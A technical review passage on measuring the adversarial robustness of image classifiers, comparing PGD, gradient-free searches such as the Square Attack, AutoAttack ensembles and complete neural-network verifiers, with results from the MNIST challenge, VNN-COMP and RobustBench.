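The most direct claim that a gradient-free search beats PGD concerns the *MNIST challenge*, in which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited researchers to attack an adversarially trained network with ε = 0.3. Roith and colleagues report that consensus-based optimisation, a population search, reduced the network's accuracy to 88.53%, compared with 89.62% for PGD. They conclude that their method can beat gradient-based methods in this case.

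The table places that result among others on the same network. The leaderboard gives no budget for the last three attacks.

| Attack | Forward passes per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, cross-entropy | 3 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 run | 300 | 92.52% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy, 1 run | 300 | 90.57% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR, 5 runs | 1,500 | 89.75% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR, 9 runs | 2,700 | 90.57% |
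| Square Attack, 1 run | 5,000 | 88.56% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 runs | 15,000 | 89.62% |
| Consensus-based optimisation, 5 runs | 1,000,000 | 88.53% |
| Square Attack, 50 runs | 1,000,000 | 88.25% |
| MultiTargeted | – | 88.36% |
| PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | – | 88.13% |
| Guided Local Attack | – | 88.00% |

The consensus-based search used about 67 times as much computation as PGD. Restarts help PGD on this network, since going from one run to 50 lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. With the margin loss, the drop was 3.3 points, from 93.04% to 89.71%. An equal budget would allow PGD about 3,300 runs, but the leaderboard has no result for that many. With those extra runs, PGD might have closed the 1.09-point gap or kept missing the same images.

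The PGD baseline was also old and simple. Roith and colleagues list 89.62% twice, once for PGD and once for the 2017 winner of the white-box contest. On the leaderboard, both are the same entry, which the organisers submitted as a starting point.

Their comparison with the 2017 winner among attackers without access, at 92.76%, also involves attacks run under different conditions. Madry and colleagues were then keeping the network's weights secret, and contestants submitted a finished set of altered images. They had to rely on transfer, whereas the consensus-based search could query the network a million times per image.

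Several older attacks had already reduced the model's accuracy further than the consensus-based search did. MultiTargeted, by Gowal and colleagues, runs PGD against several target classes and reduced accuracy to 88.36% in 2019. PGD with Output Diversified Initialization, which chooses starting points that give widely differing outputs, reduced it to 88.13% in 2020. Guided Local Attack, which also has full access to the model, reduced it to 88.00% in 2021. The consensus-based search's 88.53% would rank ninth on the final leaderboard.

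The Square Attack is stronger evidence for gradient-free search. A single run with 5,000 queries left 88.56% accuracy, more than a percentage point lower than PGD with 50 restarts, and used a third of the computation. It nearly matched the consensus-based search with 1/200 of the queries. With a million queries, the Square Attack lowered accuracy by another 0.31 points. Accuracy was still 0.12 points, or 12 images, higher than under PGD with the better starting points.

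Gradient-free search therefore beats textbook PGD on this network, and can do so with less computation. Better versions of PGD reached lower accuracies, however, so the evidence does not show that gradient-free search beats gradient-based attacks in general. Without knowing the budgets for those versions, we can't tell which approach needs less computation to reach such accuracies. The choice of gradient-free search also matters, since SignHunter left 91.47% accuracy, making it a weaker attack than PGD with 50 restarts.

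The Square Attack's advantage extends to other MNIST networks. Croce and Hein tested nine. On eight, a single run of the Square Attack lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 5.6 points more than targeted Auto-PGD did, and on the ninth both attacks reduced it to 0%. Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked an MNIST network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. With 50 runs of 20,000 queries, they reduced its accuracy to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best earlier attack with full access to the network.

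This advantage mostly disappears on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One likely reason is that their images have more dimensions, so a budget of 5,000 queries allows about six per dimension on MNIST but only 1.6 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on ImageNet. Misleading gradients on the MNIST networks may also contribute, because targeted Auto-PGD did worse than the untargeted version on most of them, whereas it usually does better elsewhere. Results on MNIST may therefore not carry over to larger images.

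### What each pattern suggests

The same gap can have several causes, so the most useful test is to change PGD and see whether the gap closes.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| PGD breaks more images and the search adds almost none | The gradients work | Try a search that moves differently |
| The search finds many new failures, but a new loss lets PGD catch up | Cross-entropy was a poor guide or its gradient vanished | Use the better loss and check its targeted version |
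| The search finds many new failures, but restarts let PGD catch up | Most starting points lead to poor local maxima | Add restarts or choose more varied starting points |
| The search stays ahead whatever the loss or number of restarts | The gradient is missing, random or wrong at small scales | Repair the gradient with BPDA or averaging |
| Each attack breaks many images that the other misses | Neither search is thorough | Count the failures from both and add another attack |
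| Only PGD succeeds | The gradient-free search is too weak for this model | Measure how many of PGD's failures it can find |
| Neither attack succeeds | The model is robust, or both attacks are failing | Raise ε and run the other tests for a failed attack |

A few extra failures are normal and do not by themselves indicate masking. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks above, the gradient-free searches added at most 0.24 points, while on the masked models the gap was often 20 points or more. Gaps of one to six points, like those on MNIST, are harder to interpret. Investigating them takes little compute, because PGD with many restarts only needs to be rerun on the images that the other search broke.

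The evaluator can also start PGD from a correctly classified point close to an adversarial example that the evolution strategy found. If PGD then reaches a misclassified point, its usual starting points were probably the problem. If it moves away from the nearby adversarial example, the local gradient or the loss is sending it in the wrong direction.

When each attack breaks images that the other misses, even the lower of the two accuracies overestimates the network's robust accuracy. On Xiao and colleagues' network, the Square Attack was the strongest single attack, reducing accuracy to 20.44%. All four attacks in AutoAttack together reduced it to 18.50%, so the gradient-based attacks broke almost 2% of all images in addition to those the Square Attack broke.

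When only PGD succeeds, the gradient-free search was usually too weak. A CIFAR-10 network by Chan and colleagues classified 93.79% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 2.06% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, but only to 71.43% under the gradient-free Square Attack. For JEM-0, a classifier that also models how likely an image is, the figures were 7.19% and 73.12%. An evaluator who used only the Square Attack would have found both models highly robust.

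Random model outputs can widen the gap between the two attacks. A randomised ensemble by Wang and colleagues had 82.39% accuracy without an attack, 48.81% under Auto-PGD and 78.61% under the Square Attack. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per PGD step and 20 forward passes per Square Attack proposal, and limited the Square Attack to 1,000 proposals. Even so, the Square Attack used 20,000 forward passes, more than three times the compute of 100 averaged PGD steps.

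PGD's successes also provide a way to judge the Square Attack. It broke about 79% as many images as targeted Auto-PGD on the CIFAR-10 challenge network, 46% as many on the ImageNet network and 24% as many on Chan and colleagues' network. These figures are upper limits on the share of Auto-PGD's successes that the Square Attack also found, because it may have broken some images that Auto-PGD missed. When the Square Attack fails on an image, that is therefore moderate evidence of robustness on the first network and very weak evidence on the last.

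If the attacker has the full model under the threat model, every PGD success counts, even when no gradient-free search can reproduce it. The gap matters more for a service that hides its weights and limits queries, because it suggests that an attacker who sees only scores would have a harder time. That attacker might still transfer adversarial examples from a substitute model.

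## Checking attacks against exact answers

On a small enough network, a complete verifier can determine whether an image that survived every attack is robust, either by finding a misclassified point in the perturbation ball or by proving that none exists. An evaluator can then count exactly how many failures PGD or an evolution strategy missed. On larger networks the verifier runs out of time on some images, but the images it resolves still limit the gap between measured and true robust accuracy.

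### How complete verification works

Most verifiers exploit the structure of ReLU networks. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs y = max(0, x). It is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output of x. Once we fix the state of every unit, the network is linear, and finding the lowest margin in an l-infinity ball becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. But k units that could be in either state have up to 2^k combinations.

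Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each such unit a switch a that can only be 0 or 1. If the unit's input always lies between l and u within the ball, with l below zero and u above it, the constraints are

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le x-l\,(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}$$

Setting a = 0 forces y to be zero, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal x. A unit needs no switch if its bounds show that it is always on or always off. Tjeng and colleagues therefore compute rough bounds first and tighten them only for units whose state is still undetermined. On one MNIST network with 4,804 units, an average of 121 could change state in a ball of radius 0.1.

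The solver then proceeds by branch and bound.

1. Compute a lower bound on the true class's margin, for example by letting every switch take any value between 0 and 1.
2. If the bound is above zero, this part of the problem is safe.
3. If not, run the network at the point that gave the bound. If the network errs, return the point as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, choose a unit whose state is open, split the problem into one case with the unit on and one with it off, and go back to line 1 for each.

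Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by d, between −0.1 and 0.1. Two units output max(0, d) and max(0, −d), and the true class's margin is 0.15 minus both outputs. A quick bound lets both outputs reach 0.1 at once, which gives a margin of 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05 and so doesn't show whether the image is robust. Splitting on whether the first unit is on or off resolves this. If it is on, d is at least zero, so the second unit outputs zero and the margin is at least 0.05. If it is off, only the second unit can be active, and the margin is again at least 0.05. The margin is positive in both cases, so the image is robust. If the margin had started at 0.08, the first case would have given −0.02 at d = 0.1, which is a real adversarial example.

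On the MNIST network above, the solver settled more than 95% of images without any splits. The guarantee requires a network built from piecewise linear parts and a ball with flat sides, such as the l-infinity box. An l2 ball needs a solver that handles quadratic constraints.

### The bracket between attack and proof

Even a complete verifier leaves images undecided if it has a time limit. Its proofs and the attack's successes then bracket the true value:

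$$A_{\text{verified}}\;\le\;A_{\text{true}}\;\le\;A_{\text{attacked}}$$

Suppose a model keeps 60% accuracy under an attack on 1,000 images. The evaluator runs a verifier on the 600 surviving images, and it proves 520 robust and times out on 80. True robust accuracy is therefore between 52% and 60%. If a longer run finds counterexamples for 30 of the 80 and proves another 20 robust, the range narrows to 54% to 57%, and the attack must have missed between 30 and 60 vulnerable images. When no image is left undecided, the evaluator knows exactly how many vulnerable images the attack missed.

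Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give the data for six real brackets. The networks were trained with certified training, which uses computed upper bounds on the worst-case loss rather than only the points an attack finds. For each network, the verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images.

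| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy without attack | Proved robust | Undecided | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
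| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network's proven accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's. The wide network could still be more robust, because the verifier left more than twice as many images undecided for it as for the standard network.

Incomplete verifiers compute bounds without fully splitting the problem into cases. They are faster than complete verifiers, but their lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example can be very loose. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the lower bound from the best of these methods was less than half the true l-infinity distance.

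### Early comparisons with exact answers

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested how close an attack's adversarial examples were to the original images, compared with the closest possible ones. They used an MNIST network with three layers of 24 units. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong classes, they started with an adversarial example found by Carlini and Wagner's attack. The verifier Reluplex then checked whether one existed closer to the original image, and a binary search narrowed the smallest possible distance to within 0.001.

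In l-infinity distance, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases on an ordinary network and 81 on an adversarially trained one. In those cases, the nearest adversarial example was on average about 12% closer than the one the attack found, and in many it was 30% to 40% closer. On the adversarially trained network, the average distance was 0.193 for the nearest example and 0.211 for the attack's. An image with those distances would look robust at ε = 0.2 although it is vulnerable.

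In the worst cases, gradient descent initially moved away from the nearest adversarial example. A small first step towards that example was enough for the attack to reach it, but random first steps did not help much.

The same method also tested adversarial training. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished on both the original and the adversarially trained network, training raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can overturn that result for those cases. In seven of the 35, however, training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by an average of 12.8%.

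Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with exact answers on the whole MNIST test set. Each row below is a separate network that has the same architecture as the others and was given certified training for that ε. The last column counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

| ε | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Gap in points | Share of vulnerable images PGD missed |
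|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 | 43% |

PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original image. Its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε, probably because fewer starting points then lead to an adversarial example. This breakdown by distance used one PGD run per image, so restarts would probably have found some of the examples it missed. Tjeng and colleagues also point out that someone could make a network look robust to PGD by deliberately training it to have many adversarial examples just inside the ε-ball.

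On the two CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy under PGD was at most two percentage points above the true robust accuracy. At 2/255, PGD left a small network with 51.77% accuracy, while the verifier put the true value between 49.80% and 50.16%. At 8/255, PGD left a residual network of 107,496 units with 23.48% accuracy, and the verifier put the true value between 22.40% and 22.71%. These comparisons predate Auto-PGD and the targeted DLR loss, so today's attacks might miss fewer images.

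### What current verifiers can settle

An annual competition now compares verifiers on shared problems and comparable hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, passes linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor and tightens them by adjusting their slopes and splitting units. It solved 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came second.

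Many of those problems involve small controllers with only a few inputs. The table shows four sets that use images or were designed to test verifiers. The PGD column comes from SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs PGD and then tries to prove robustness without splitting.

| Problem set | Problems | Counterexamples from PGD | Most counterexamples by one tool | Most proofs by one tool |
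|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 200 | 33 | 33 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 200 | 35 | 39 | 139 |
| Hard images from the six certified networks | 60 | 11 | 11 | 27 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 0 | 45 | 14 |

On the first three sets, PGD found nearly every counterexample that any verifier found. The result on the certified networks is the most informative, because the organisers chose those images by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them, without selecting for successful attacks. But the best tool left 22 of the 60 images undecided, and some of those may have counterexamples that PGD missed.

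SoundnessBench contains counterexamples deliberately hidden from PGD. It shows that a network can withstand PGD and still have adversarial examples that a verifier can find, but not how often ordinary training produces such a network.

The largest image classifier in the competition was VGG-16, with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. In some of these, the attacker can change only one pixel, which makes them much easier than the usual test, where every pixel can change. Parameter counts also don't reliably indicate difficulty. One set of problems included networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and several tools solved all of them.

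A proof also depends on the software being correct. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 answers from the verifier NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but networks run with limited precision and round their results. If the margin is extremely close to zero, the predicted class can depend on the software that runs the network. The 2026 rules require every counterexample to lie strictly within the permitted inputs. If rounding alone might explain the error, the example earns points but does not count as evidence against another tool's proof. Checking a proof is harder than checking a counterexample, because it requires a second verifier or a proof that other software can read.

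### Why these results may not carry over

Verification works best on networks trained to be easy to verify. When Tjeng and colleagues used PGD examples to retrain the architecture from their exact MNIST comparison, the average number of units that could change state within a ball of radius 0.1 rose from 121 to 546, and the average verification time per image rose from 3.5 to 136 seconds. The verifier could only place robust accuracy between 92.79% and 95.79%. Accuracy under PGD was 95.90%, which overestimates robust accuracy by between 0.11 and 3.11 percentage points.

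The certified networks also differ from the models that evaluators usually attack. At 8/255, the better of the two CIFAR-10 networks above classifies 57.19% of unaltered images correctly and has a robust accuracy of at most 36.83%. Both figures are far below those of the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard. PGD may miss more or fewer failures on the leaderboard model than on a network trained for tight bounds.

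For transformers, the competition's designers had to shrink the networks to two or three layers and use an ε of only 1/255. They also removed images that PGD broke with 1,000 restarts and images that were proved robust with a simple bound. The remaining images are useful for comparing verifiers, but results on them cannot establish the network's robust accuracy, let alone that of a full-sized transformer.

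An evaluator also can't assume that the undecided images are like the decided ones. Verification tends to be harder when the lowest margin in the ball is close to zero, and PGD is also more likely to miss an adversarial example that barely fits inside the ball. If PGD missed 2% of the vulnerable images that the verifier settled, it could easily have missed a larger share of the vulnerable ones among the rest.

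### Solvers that check for stationarity

When a network is too large to verify, an evaluator can still check whether the attack stopped too early by running it for longer. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, ran Auto-PGD for up to 500 iterations on CIFAR-10 images and found that it often reached its highest loss only after more than the 100 iterations that AutoAttack allows.

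Liang and colleagues replaced PGD with PyGRANSO, a general solver for constrained problems. It stops when both the constraint violation and the estimated distance from a stationary point are small enough. At a stationary point, no small permitted move raises the loss to first order. If the solver runs out of iterations first, the evaluator can see from these two values which condition failed. To speed up the solver, they combined the thousands of limits on individual pixel values into a single constraint on the Euclidean length of the vector of violations.

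The size of the gradient alone would be a poor test. Tong, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) that a ReLU network's gradient is constant within each linear region and that local maxima lie on the boundaries between regions. For example, the loss −|d − 0.02| has a slope of 1 below its peak and −1 above it, so the slope is never close to zero. PyGRANSO's test draws on a method that combines gradients from several nearby points, which reveals the peak in this example because the two slopes cancel.

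With cross-entropy and the margin loss combined, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity ε of 0.03 was 67.33% under Auto-PGD and 68.17% under the solver. Counting the successes of both attacks lowered accuracy to 67.26%, so the solver added only 0.07 points, and it took about ten times as long. With cross-entropy alone, accuracy was 69.44% under Auto-PGD and 88.71% under the solver, so a more careful solver does not make up for a badly chosen loss. The solver's main advantage is that it can handle unusual perturbation limits, such as those based on perceived similarity, for which PGD has no simple projection.

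The method requires the loss and the distance measure to have gradients almost everywhere. A run that meets both stopping conditions has found only an approximately stationary point, and the loss may be higher elsewhere in the ball. Liang and colleagues allowed a total constraint violation of 0.01, so an evaluator should project the final point back into the ball and run the classifier again before counting the attack as a success.

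### A black-box search with a guarantee

In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, their attack will find an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds using only the target model's answers. They first query the target on the original image and 299 similar ones, then train a substitute network to give the same answers. Each round has three steps.

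1. Attack the substitute with a gradient method.
2. Query the target on the resulting image, and stop if it errs.
3. If it does not, add the image and the target's answer to the training data, shrink the search region around that image, and train a new substitute.

The new region's radius is a fixed fraction of the distance between the last two attack images, and the region never extends outside the original ball. Each failure therefore forces the next substitute to agree with the target at a point close to the next search. This makes it harder for the substitute to classify that point correctly and still have a nearby adversarial example that does not fool the target.

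The proof assumes that every substitute matches the target on all its training images, with its top class ahead of the next by at least a fixed amount. The method also assumes that the gradient attack finds an adversarial example for the substitute in every round, even as the region shrinks. If the target is robust throughout the ball, it has no adversarial example there, so these conditions cannot all hold indefinitely. When the attack fails, the evaluator cannot tell whether the image is robust, the substitute was a poor match or the gradient attack was too weak, so proving robustness still requires a verifier. Chistyakova and Pautov report better results than existing black-box attacks on ImageNet, including on vision transformers.

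## Combining attacks and reporting the number

An evaluator who runs several attacks on one model gets a robust accuracy for each. A single successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, so the evaluator should count an image as robust only if every attack failed on it.

### The worst case for each image

Suppose that, of 1,000 images, a model still classifies 520 correctly under PGD, 540 under the Square Attack, and 505 under both. The combined robust accuracy is then 50.5%.

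| | Square Attack fails | Square Attack succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD fails | 505 | 15 | 520 |
| PGD succeeds | 35 | 445 | 480 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

In general, let r be 1 if image i survives attack a, and 0 if it does not. For N images,

$$A_{\text{combined}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_a\, r_{a,i}$$

Averaging the two accuracies would give 53%, and reporting the lower one would give 52%. Both are too high, because the Square Attack breaks 15 of the 520 inputs that PGD failed to break.

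The evaluator has to save the outcome for every image, because the combined figure can't be calculated from each attack's total. If 520 of 1,000 images survive one attack and 540 survive the other, anywhere from 60 to 520 could survive both. The attacks must also use the same images, model and perturbation ball.

Randomised models need more care because an attack with many tries can succeed by luck. If a model misclassifies an image on 5% of runs, 100 runs will produce at least one error 99.4% of the time. Croce and Hein therefore ran the model five times on each attack's result and kept the result it misclassified most often for each image. Scoring the chosen results on fresh runs prevents chance errors in the first runs from inflating the measured error rate.

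### AutoAttack

AutoAttack applies this rule to four attacks with fixed settings, so the evaluator has nothing to tune. It runs them in the order below, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break.

| Attack | Settings | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | A high loss inside the ball |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 9 target classes, 100 steps each | A chosen wrong class inside the ball |
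| Targeted FAB | 9 target classes, 100 steps each | The smallest change that gives a chosen wrong class |
| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | A high margin loss, without gradients |

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat and steps towards the nearest point on it. When it reaches a misclassified point, it moves back towards the original image to look for a smaller change. It succeeds if the smallest change it finds is within ε. Croce and Hein chose the targeted version because the untargeted one needs a gradient for every class at each step, which takes too much time and memory on ImageNet.

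If one gradient takes as much compute as three forward passes, testing an image that survives all four attacks takes the equivalent of about 10,700 forward passes. The Square Attack accounts for nearly half of them. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, it used about 22 million queries to find at most 24 new failures.

The ensemble includes the Square Attack for models like the k-winners-take-all network, whose rough loss surface makes gradients misleading. FAB broke none of the images this network classified correctly, and neither version of Auto-PGD brought accuracy below 32%. With the Square Attack, the ensemble lowered accuracy to 18.50%. That was still far too high, because accuracy fell to 8.0% when Croce and Hein gave the Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts on 500 images.

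The standard run also stops after 5,000 queries, although it follows a schedule of square sizes meant for 10,000. When it stops, the squares on a CIFAR-10 image are still about four pixels wide. A full run would shrink them to about two.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 deterministic models, 48 were less robust than their designers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points and 8 by more than 30. All 9 randomised models were also less robust than reported, 7 of them by more than 10 points. Some of the original figures came from part of the test set, which could explain small differences but not ones this large.

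The only exception was a network by Qin and colleagues, for which AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one. They had used 180 restarts of 200 PGD steps, which took about ten times as much computation as AutoAttack.

Among the 25 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one by Zhang and Xu had the highest reported accuracy, 68.7%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 36.45%, which moved the network to 17th place. The network by Carmon and colleagues then ranked first, as its accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 59.53%.

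The next table shows what each attack contributed on the 49 deterministic models. The last column gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between a model's accuracy under that attack and its accuracy under the best single attack on the same model.

| Attack | Models on which it beat the reported evaluation | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 21 | 89 |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 45 | 12 |
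| Targeted FAB | 39 | 59 |
| Square Attack | 17, including all 9 on MNIST | 89 |

Croce and Hein give the Square Attack's largest shortfall as 70 points, but their supplementary results include a network with 88.55% accuracy under the Square Attack and 0.01% under targeted Auto-PGD.

Combining the attacks lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points compared with the best single attack on each model. The ensemble therefore mainly protects against choosing the wrong attack. Running only targeted Auto-PGD would have given an accuracy within about 14 points of AutoAttack's on every model, while running only Auto-PGD with cross-entropy could have given one that was off by 89 points.

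### The leaderboard in 2026

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on each model and also records lower accuracies from other attacks. It ranks models by the best known robust accuracy, which is the lower of the two. As of April 2026, the leader on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was a large network trained with 300 million synthetic images. RobustBench lists its accuracy as 93.68% without an attack and 73.71% under attack. The accuracy under attack is 14 points higher than the best CIFAR-10 result at the same ε in the 2020 re-evaluation.

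The network with the highest AutoAttack accuracy, 75.28%, ranks second because Auto-PGD with BPDA reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. It adds an operation called MeanSparse to an adversarially trained network, and BPDA replaces that operation's gradient with a smoother one. Similarly, on CIFAR-100, a MeanSparse network fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the leader's 42.66%.

Of the 98 defended models in the CIFAR-10 table, only five have a best known accuracy more than 0.2 points below their AutoAttack figure.

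| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, larger network | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, smaller network | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| MixedNUTS, a mixture of two classifiers | 70.08% | 69.71% | Adaptive AutoAttack |
| Network with a differential-equation block | 71.28% | 64.20% | Examples transferred from the network it was built on |
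| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 restarts of the Square Attack and one of Auto-PGD |

All five add something to an ordinary network or change how it computes. For most models the two figures agree, but this may only mean that nobody has submitted a stronger attack. RobustBench also generally admits only deterministic models that have usable gradients and run no optimisation loop while classifying, and AutoAttack works best on such models.

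The best known figure can also lag behind published results. Xie and colleagues combined 17 gradient-based attacks on ten leading CIFAR-10 models. On nine of them, the combination left accuracy 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points lower than AutoAttack did. On the tenth, another mixture of two classifiers, accuracy fell from 68.06% to 67.07%, but the leaderboard still listed 68.06% in April 2026.

A much smaller ensemble also beats AutoAttack, though usually by less. Xie and colleagues combined their probability margin attack with targeted Auto-PGD. On all 29 models they tested, the combination lowered accuracy by 0.02 to 0.15 points more than AutoAttack did, in a quarter of the time. But it includes no gradient-free search, so it would be a poor choice for a model with misleading gradients.

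### Attacks designed for the defence

A fixed ensemble of attacks cannot be tailored to a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they examined, which came from three leading machine learning conferences, using nine different objective functions. The designers of each defence had already tried an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence. Against a k-winners-take-all network with adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues used NES to reduce accuracy to 0.16%.

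Designing such attacks takes expertise and time. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) automated part of the work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. Their tool first looks for a version of the model that is easier to attack, by removing layers or applying BPDA. It then tries combinations of eight attacks, including PGD, NES and the Square Attack, with different losses and settings. It tests each candidate on about 100 images, keeps the best quarter of the candidates, doubles the number of images and repeats until one attack remains. It then searches for a second attack on the images on which the first failed, and then for a third.

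On 10 of 24 defences, this search lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack did. The table shows some of the results. The first four rows use an ε of 4/255, and the others use 8/255 or slightly less.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | 22.30% | 12.14% |
| k-winners-take-all | 19.82% | 11.11% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 64.91% | 63.56% |
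| The same, with up to 30 seconds per image for each attack | 64.91% | 17.70% |
| Adversarial training with random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% |
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 39.54% |
| The same, with eight attacks instead of three | 77.64% | 26.87% |
| Adversarial training, network of Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | 59.51% |

Differences in computation explain part of the largest gaps. The attack that reached 17.70% ran for 2,280 minutes, compared with 157 for AutoAttack. A shorter search had gained only 1.35 points on the same network.

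The detector shows a different weakness of a fixed test. A detector rejects suspicious inputs, so an adversarial example has to fool the classifier without being suspicious, and AutoAttack is designed only to fool the classifier. Against another detector, the best attack Yao and colleagues found was a fairly weak version of PGD. It worked because the detector checked for overconfidence in the classifier, which this attack did not cause.

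On the five RobustBench models with adversarial training, the search changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and every attack it found was a version of Auto-PGD. This matches the leaderboard, where AutoAttack is usually close for ordinary adversarially trained networks but can be far off when a defence adds a new component. The automated search can only recombine known parts, and for one older defence it did 0.37 points worse than AutoAttack.

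Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defence. It works well for this purpose, because it would have exposed most of the overestimates of robustness they found in 2020 without being tailored to the defences. A defence that passes still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it. The same probably holds for defences of language models, since an attacker who knows how such a defence works can also design an attack to get around it.

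### Different code for the same attack

Two evaluators who name the same attack may run different code. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which tested 102 gradient-based attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. It limits the total number of forward and backward passes and keeps the best point each attack finds, even if the attack's own code would have returned a later one.

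It then applies the worst-case rule at every perturbation size ε. For each network, it plots accuracy against ε for every attack and takes the lowest accuracy any attack reached at each ε. An attack's optimality score depends on the area between its curve and this lowest curve. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best known result at every ε.

On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues attribute these gaps to details such as the loss and the number of restarts. They also found attacks that crashed or mishandled class labels. The scores cover a whole range of ε, so they don't translate directly into points of robust accuracy. They also don't show how close any attack comes to the true worst case, because they are measured against the lowest curve from the same set of attacks.

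An evaluator can catch a bad attack implementation by first running it on a public model with a known result. For example, the network of Carmon and colleagues has 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack. If a supposedly identical setup gives 65%, the evaluator should fix the code before testing anything else.

### Hybrids of evolutionary and gradient search

Instead of running PGD and an evolutionary search separately, an evaluator can build gradients into the evolutionary search. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, do this in a genetic algorithm. In place of ordinary crossover, which mixes the colour values of two parents at random, their version joins the parents δ₁ and δ₂ by a curve:

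$$B(t)=(1-t)^2\,\delta_1+2t(1-t)\,\delta_c+t^2\,\delta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

The curve runs from one parent to the other, and the control point δ_c sets how it bends. The attack begins with δ_c halfway between the parents and takes five gradient steps to raise the loss at three points on the curve. It then picks the best point it has sampled from each half as the two offspring.

On undefended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, this worked far better than ordinary crossover. In an l2 ball on CIFAR-10, the success rate rose from 6.7% to 100%. For l-infinity, where ordinary crossover already succeeded on 93.3% of images, the average number of forward passes fell from 12,329 to 628, not counting backward passes. With a population of 30, one generation takes 375 forward passes and about 225 backward passes, which is more computation than 200 steps of PGD.

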